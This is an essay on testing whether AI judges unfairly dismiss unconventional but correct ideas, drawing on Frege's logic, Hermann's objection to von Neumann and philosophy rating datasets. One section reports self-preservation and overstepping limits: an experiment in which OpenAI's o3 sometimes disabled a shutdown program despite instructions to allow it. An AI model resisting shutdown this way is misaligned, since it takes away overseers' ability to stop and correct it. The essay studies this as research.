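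The evidence on ranking is mixed. The lower scores for disruptive papers suggest that AI judges are harsh on unusual work, and *Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?* reports that automated judges often prefer conventional ideas. But Jiang's judge gave high marks for novelty to ideas that led nowhere. These findings could be compatible, because an idea can sound new without being unusual. For example, a "unified framework" for a fashionable topic sounds original but takes a very familiar form. The mite theory sounds quite modest, even though it contradicts what every pear grower believes. AI judges might give higher scores to the first kind of novelty than to the second, but none of these tests compares them directly.

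The best guess is probably that AI judges with ordinary instructions are lenient in general and somewhat harsh on unconventional ideas. The general leniency is well supported. The evidence for harshness is mainly small correlations and labels that reward conventional work, and a test with correct and incorrect ideas, both conventional and unconventional, could easily overturn that part of the guess.

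The guess may also be out of date. Most of these judges are models from 2024 and 2025, and the newest include Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. None of the tests covers GPT-6 Astra or its competitors. A more capable model should follow unfamiliar arguments better, which would raise its discrimination, but its threshold could still be too high or too low. Anyone using a new model as a judge should measure both again, with the instructions it will have in real use.

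## Using the test for philosophy and AI alignment

Geologists accepted continental drift after researchers found magnetic stripes on the sea floor, which could easily have been absent. Philosophers rarely get evidence like that. A philosophical view may gain followers because its arguments are better, because a famous department teaches it, or because its opponents have retired. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) point out in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* that philosophers have settled few of their large debates, although both sides often agree about which arguments are important.

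There are therefore fewer usable cases for testing how a judge treats new arguments in philosophy or AI alignment, and most of those cases need more care.

### Sorting the candidates

The compiler can sort candidates by what changed people's minds:

| What happened | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody proved a formal result | A new logic captures inferences that the old one could not | Can enter if experts first rejected it |
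| Somebody exposed an error | A respected proof relies on an assumption that may be false | Can enter, but the tester should report it separately |
| A position gained followers | Free will is compatible with determinism | Leave out |

For the second row, a sensible rule is to count an error as exposed only if people who had relied on the argument later gave it up or repaired it. They had a reason to resist, so their concession is better evidence than a count of followers, though both sides could still share a mistake.

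Foils are hard to find too. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog, a pseudonymous philosophy blogger, says that philosophers now plausibly know that logical positivism is false. Logical positivists held, roughly, that a statement about the world means nothing unless observation could check it. But many serious philosophers once accepted logical positivism, so it has the same fault as N-rays, because a judge could get it right by going against the opinion of the day.

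### Frege's logic

In 1879 the German mathematician Gottlob Frege published *Begriffsschrift*, a short book containing a new system of logic. Its main advance was a way to handle sentences that mix "every" and "some". "Every student admires some teacher" can mean that all the students admire the same teacher, or only that each student admires at least one. In modern notation, which looks nothing like Frege's, the two readings are:

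- ∃y ∀x A(x, y): there is a teacher whom every student admires
- ∀x ∃y A(x, y): for every student, there is a teacher whom that student admires

The first implies the second, but not vice versa. George Boole's algebra, the leading system of the day, had no good way to express the difference.

The reviews were unenthusiastic. In 1880 Ernst Schröder, who worked in Boole's tradition, complained that Frege had ignored Boole's work and repeated much of it in a clumsier form. John Venn, reviewing the book in *Mind* the same year, also found the system cumbersome and far inferior to Boole's. Frege wrote a long reply explaining what his logic could do that Boole's could not, and three journals rejected it.

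Logicians later adopted Frege's ideas, with help from Bertrand Russell and from Charles Peirce's group, which had reached similar ideas independently. Around 1930 Kurt Gödel proved that rules like Frege's are enough to derive every valid inference in the basic part of this logic. The case therefore has documented rejections and about the best grounds for acceptance any idea could have.

The compiler still has to choose the claim carefully. Schröder and Venn were right that Frege's notation was awkward, and nobody uses it today. Frege's later attempt to derive arithmetic from logic also failed. It relied on the assumption that for every condition there is a collection of exactly the things that meet it. In 1902 Russell showed that this leads to a contradiction, because the collection of all collections that don't contain themselves would contain itself if and only if it didn't. The test could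 use this assumption as a conventional wrong idea, since it had seemed natural and a careful reader could have found the contradiction.

Frege's logic, though, is too much like mathematics to be a good test of philosophical judgement. It is also so famous that most judges, human or AI, would recognise it.

### Hermann's objection to von Neumann

Grete Hermann's case requires judgement closer to a philosopher's. Quantum mechanics usually predicts only the probability of each measurement result. *Hidden variables* would be further facts about a particle that fix the result in advance. In 1932 the mathematician John von Neumann published what many physicists took to be a proof that no such facts could exist.

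One of his assumptions was that the average of R + S is the average of R plus the average of S, even if nobody can measure R and S together. This holds for ordinary quantum states. For example, an electron's spin along either of two perpendicular directions always measures +1 or −1. The quantity that quantum mechanics treats as the sum of the two spins needs a separate measurement, which gives +1.41 or −1.41 (the square root of 2). If the electron's spin points halfway between the two directions, each spin averages about 0.71 and the sum always measures 1.41, so the averages add.

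If hidden variables fix every result, then for an electron with all its hidden variables specified, the average of each measurement is its result. The results would then have to add up too, but two numbers that are each 1 or −1 can only add up to 2, 0 or −2. So if averages must add up even for such an electron, hidden variables are impossible.

Hermann objected in 1935 that quantum mechanics shows only that averages add for groups of systems in the same quantum state. If an undiscovered feature divides such a group into smaller ones, the averages might not add within the smaller groups. She argued that assuming they do means assuming that no such feature matters, which is what the proof was supposed to show. John Bell published much the same criticism in 1966, apparently without knowing hers. By then David Bohm had built a theory with hidden variables that makes the same predictions as ordinary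 quantum mechanics.

Scholars still disagree about whether she was right, so this is a less ideal example of a vindicated idea than it sounds. They disagree about what "sum" means when two quantities can't be measured together. Bub (2010), in *Von Neumann's 'No Hidden Variables' Proof*, argues that von Neumann defined the sum as the quantity whose average is the sum of the two averages. On this reading, the averages add by definition, so the assumption can't be a mistake. The proof then rules out only hidden-variable theories that keep quantum mechanics' link between physical quantities and the mathematical operators that represent them. Bohm's theory breaks that link. In it, a particle in a closed box can be at rest even though anyone measuring its momentum would find it moving.

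Dieks (2018), in *Von Neumann's Impossibility Proof*, agrees with Bub and adds that von Neumann never claimed to have excluded hidden variables altogether. Mermin and Schack (2018), in *Homer nodded*, reply that von Neumann's other assumptions provide a second way to define the sum, by adding the operators. The claim about averages can be false under that definition, and they think von Neumann overlooked this. The argument continues, and *Hidden Variables* (2024) again tries to rehabilitate von Neumann's analysis.

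The story that Hermann's criticism was neglected is also incomplete. *Schrödinger's unpublished hidden-variable model in the 1944-45 debate* (Del Santo, 2026) says that it went almost entirely unnoticed, possibly in part because she was a young woman and an outsider among the physicists. But Dieks found that Bohr, Heisenberg and the young physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker had taken an earlier version seriously in 1933. Von Weizsäcker conceded to her that the mathematics alone could not rule out a deterministic theory, though he thought there were strong physical reasons against one.

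Hermann then published the full argument in a little-known philosophy series. She left von Neumann out of the summary she wrote for a well-known science journal, and concluded that physicists didn't need to look for hidden variables anyway. Most physicists may never have seen the objection, in which case they couldn't have resisted it.

The claim "Von Neumann's proof is circular" therefore fails the entry rule in two ways, because the outcome is in dispute and nobody seems to have rejected the claim in print at the time. The compiler could instead use the claim that a theory with hidden variables can match the predictions of quantum mechanics. Bohm's theory shows that this claim is true, and Del Santo documents rejections from the period. He describes a debate in *Nature* in 1944 and 1945 in which two contributors used von Neumann's proof to argue that hidden variables were impossible. The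 item could present Hermann's objection as the evidence. A judge who finds the objection persuasive has done some conceptual work, but the tester shouldn't require that reason for full credit while experts disagree about it.

### A machine that resists being switched off

AI alignment is a young field, so few of its ideas have had time to be rejected and later accepted. One possible example is the claim that an AI system may resist being switched off even if nobody gave it the goal of surviving. Steve Omohundro argued for a version of this in 2008. Staying switched on helps with almost any goal. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot that can't fetch coffee if it has been switched off.

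In 2019 the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, dismissed such fears in *Scientific American*. They argued that animals have a survival instinct because they evolved, and that AI systems did not evolve. In an online debate with Russell that year, LeCun accepted that a robot might protect itself in order to fetch the coffee, but thought designers could easily build in safeguards.

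In a 2025 experiment, Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave AI models a series of maths problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. OpenAI's model o3 sometimes disabled the shutdown program, even when told to allow the shutdown. This behaviour matches the argument's prediction, and nobody had deliberately trained o3 to survive.

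The cause of the resistance is still contested. When researchers at Google DeepMind reworded the instructions to make clear that the shutdown took priority over the maths, the resistance disappeared in their tests. It may therefore have come from two conflicting instructions rather than from reasoning that the models needed to stay on. Another possible cause is the many stories in their training data about machines that refuse to be switched off.

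The compiler could use a narrow claim that the experiments support, such as "an AI system with an ordinary task will sometimes interfere with its own shutdown". But the two dismissals share an author, and well-known researchers had defended the idea from the start, so "rejected" overstates its early reception. The training data of any recently trained AI judge will also include reports of the experiments. This case would fit better in a separate group of partly settled ideas than in the main score.

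### Does resistance carry over between fields?

If philosophy and alignment can supply only a few items, the tester will have to take most of them from science. Those items help only if a judge who resists new ideas in geology also resists them in philosophy, and nobody seems to have measured whether this is true.

There are reasons to expect judges to treat philosophical ideas differently from scientific ones. A judge may call the theory that mites are killing the pear trees worth pursuing because a trial would be easy to run and would settle the question. A new argument about consciousness usually can't be tested that way. A judge who wants an experiment before taking any idea seriously could therefore be generous in science and dismiss nearly everything in philosophy.

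To find out, a tester could give many judges both kinds of item and see whether the strict ones in science are also strict in philosophy. The small sets make this difficult, because random error in each score hides the connection between them. If *r* is the true correlation, and each set has a *reliability* (the share of the variation in its scores that isn't random), then:

observed correlation = r × √(reliability in science × reliability in philosophy)

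If *r* is 0.8 and both reliabilities are 0.5, the tester will see a correlation of about 0.4. Detecting that with 80 percent power takes about 47 judges. Human volunteers could serve as these judges, but AI judges from a few companies tend to make the same mistakes, so 47 of them would provide less evidence than 47 people.

The available evidence is more about models' ability to judge arguments than their resistance to unconventional ideas. Cooper and colleagues asked AI models to rate objections to philosophical and other arguments. Models that do better on other tests generally did better on this one too, which suggests that general ability carries over. But letting a model reason at length before answering made little difference. On a measure of ranking errors where random ratings score 0.173, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.086 with extra reasoning and 0.090 without it. Claude Sonnet 4 did slightly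 worse with extra reasoning. Cooper and colleagues guess that companies train this kind of reasoning mainly on mathematics and programming, and that it doesn't generalise well to conceptual questions.

These were models from 2025 and earlier, and the pattern may be changing. In a small comparison in *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, the newer Claude Opus 4.8 had an error of 0.065 when it answered directly and 0.050 when it reasoned first.

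Cooper and colleagues also worry that safety training could make a model less willing to question widely accepted ideas, and they call such questioning an essential philosophical skill. Their ranking of models showed no sign of this, but the ranking wasn't designed to separate accepted ideas from unfamiliar ones.

### Rival schools

Philosophy also has lasting schools, which geology mostly lacks today. Their members disagree about what good work looks like, so a judge may reject an argument because it comes from a rival school rather than because it is new.

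Thelwall, Schroeder and Dhanda (2026), in *Can ChatGPT be a good follower of academic paradigms?*, studied this in sociology, which has similar divisions. For example, positivists think science can measure social facts objectively, while interpretivists think there is no neutral standpoint and that meaning comes out of everyday interaction. The researchers collected 1,490 articles from eight pairs of rival schools and had ChatGPT score each article's title and abstract from a neutral position, as a follower of the article's school, and as a follower of the rival school. When it scored as a follower, they sometimes also instructed it to oppose the other side.

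The neutral version usually gave the two schools similar scores. Followers favoured their own school only slightly, but opponents often marked an article down substantially. The accompanying explanations never seemed to give the school as the reason.

The search had assigned many of the articles in this first study to the wrong school. A second study used 3,940 better-matched articles from five pairs of rival schools and described each school's beliefs without naming the school. ChatGPT was told only to "attach less value" to the other side's belief. Articles from seven of the ten schools still got their lowest average score from the version that took the rival's side. Positivist versions scored interpretivist work especially harshly.

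The study covers only sociology, and its instructions created the bias, so it doesn't show that ChatGPT is normally partisan or how sociology compares with other subjects. But it suggests one way fields could differ. Where schools of thought persist, a few words about what to value can change which work looks good, and the judge may not reveal this in its stated reasons. A tester should record the school behind each philosophical item and include unfamiliar arguments from several schools. The instructions should be as neutral as possible, because even a phrase such as "value rigour" may favour one side.

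### Choosing methods by their record

Carl Shulman, who researches the future of AI, has proposed a more ambitious way to carry results from one field to another, which Bentham's Bulldog describes in an essay for the research group Forethought. Developers would build several AI systems far more capable than people, each with a different "epistemic constitution", or set of rules for forming beliefs. One system might give heavy weight to intuitions about particular cases, while another might favor simpler theories even when they fit the data less closely. The developers would test all the systems on questions with checkable answers, in areas such as mathematics, physical science and forecasting, and then put philosophical questions to the one with the best record.

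The historical test applies the same idea on a small scale, since it chooses judges by their record on ideas whose fate is known.

Bentham's Bulldog thinks this is arguably the most promising plan of its kind, but raises two objections. First, the best way to reason about questions whose answers can be checked may not be the best way to reason about questions whose answers can't. Second, good reasoning may not be enough in ethics, because someone who starts from the wrong intuitions could become perfectly consistent and still be wrong. The reply is that a system trained to be accurate in general may also acquire better intuitions, because it would lack some human biases, such as our trouble grasping very large numbers of people. Developers could also combine the answers of the best few systems.

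The record may also fail to distinguish between the methods that matter. Suppose two systems differ only in how far they trust moral intuitions. They will tie on questions about chemistry and election results, because those answers don't depend on moral intuitions, but they may disagree about every hard question in ethics. Agreement between systems is also less reassuring if they all learned their starting points from the same human writing.

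Choosing suitable checkable questions can reduce this problem a little. Deciding whether continental drift deserved attention in 1924 meant weighing incomplete evidence against a strong consensus, which is closer to judging a philosophical argument than solving an equation is. If Shulman's plan ever went ahead, disputes that were slow to be settled, like that one, would probably be more useful than another thousand mathematics problems.

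### Scoring arguments instead of outcomes

The main alternative is to judge individual arguments, which doesn't require knowing outcomes. Nobody knows whether utilitarianism is true, but philosophers can often agree on whether a particular objection to it is good. Cooper and colleagues based their dataset, LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), on this observation.

One of its items claims to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises:

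1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything she believes is true.
3. So Bertie ought to marry Madeline.

One critic mistakenly objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". The premise only reports somebody's moral belief, without making a moral claim. Another critic finds the hidden "ought" in the second premise, which implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. On a scale from 0 to 1, three experts scored the first objection close to 0 and the second close to 1, but Claude Opus 4 gave the first 0.9.

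By August 2026 the dataset held 1,461 objections to 560 texts, and one researcher, Emery Cooper, had rated all but 16 of them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, explains that a model's score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts', multiplied by 100. Because the experts' ratings are noisy, a perfect judge would probably score about 85.

LMCA makes up 60 percent of the Conceptual Reasoning Index. Another 20 percent measures consistency, for example whether a model ever rates "A and B" as more probable than A alone. The last 20 percent comes from 407 questions about decision theory, the study of rational choice. Many problems in decision theory have no agreed answer. In Newcomb's problem, you can take a closed box alone or take it together with a smaller, visible prize. An excellent predictor has put a fortune in the box only if it expected you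 to leave the visible prize behind, and philosophers still disagree about whether to take both. Epoch AI notes that questions about a model's attitudes to such problems don't count towards the score. The compiler has to make the same distinction between formal results and popular positions.

On August 10, 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score on the index, 73.6. Cooper and colleagues put the practical ceiling at about 91, the score a judge would get with 85 on LMCA and full marks on the other two parts.

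Expert ratings can also be used to train a judge. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports that training a fairly small open model, Qwen 3.6-27B, on LMCA's ratings closed about half the gap between it and Opus 4.8. The largest gains were on bad objections. In one part of the data, the untrained model scored 29 percent of the very weak AI-written objections at 0.9 or higher, while the trained model scored none of them that high.

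Greater strictness can't explain the whole improvement, because the main measure depends on how a judge ranks objections to the same text. Most of the improvement also remained when the objections were reworded. We still don't know how the trained judge treats good objections that look strange.

Baig and colleagues built a similar test for alignment research, called TASTE. Ten researchers scored proposals written by an AI model, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test contains 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher who felt strongly confident scored one proposal at least two points above the other on a five-point scale. Baig and colleagues estimate that another experienced researcher would pick the same proposal 77 percent of the time. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, did so 60 percent of the time, and most other models' results were indistinguishable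 from guessing.

Even the 60 percent is uncertain. For 92 independent pairs, its interval would be about 50 to 69 percent, and these pairs aren't independent because they reuse 50 proposals. The models also gave too much credit to proposals that closely answered the question shown with them, despite instructions not to focus on this, so some of their errors had little to do with taste.

Discussion and the confidence filter together raised the researchers' agreement from 53 to 68 percent. But readers are less likely to feel strongly confident about a proposal built on an unfamiliar idea, so the filter may remove exactly the proposals that would reveal a judge's resistance to such ideas.

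### Mistakes the experts share

Apart from the consistency and decision-theory parts of the index, all of these scores measure agreement with living experts, so a judge who avoids a blind spot the experts share will lose marks. Recruiting more experts won't fix this if they have the same habits. LMCA's four main raters all work on one team at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

The consistency questions don't depend on anybody's opinion, but they can't detect resistance to new ideas, because a judge who consistently gives every new idea a low probability could still get a perfect score.

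Bentham's Bulldog describes another plan, in which philosophers grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning, and the best of those systems grade the next generation. Each generation would then learn from graders slightly less able than itself. If the first philosophers marked down a certain kind of argument, every later generation could learn to do the same.

Historical cases could reveal a mistake that expert raters share, because a later proof or experiment provides the answer instead of the raters themselves. These cases can't replace expert ratings, since LMCA has more than a thousand items and a historical set will probably have forty at most, but they can be used to check the raters. The researchers who rate arguments for tests like LMCA and TASTE could first judge a set of obscure historical ideas without knowing which were later accepted. If they dismissed far more of the correct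 unconventional ideas than of the correct conventional ones, graders should reread a model's answer before marking it down for disagreeing with them about an unfamiliar argument.
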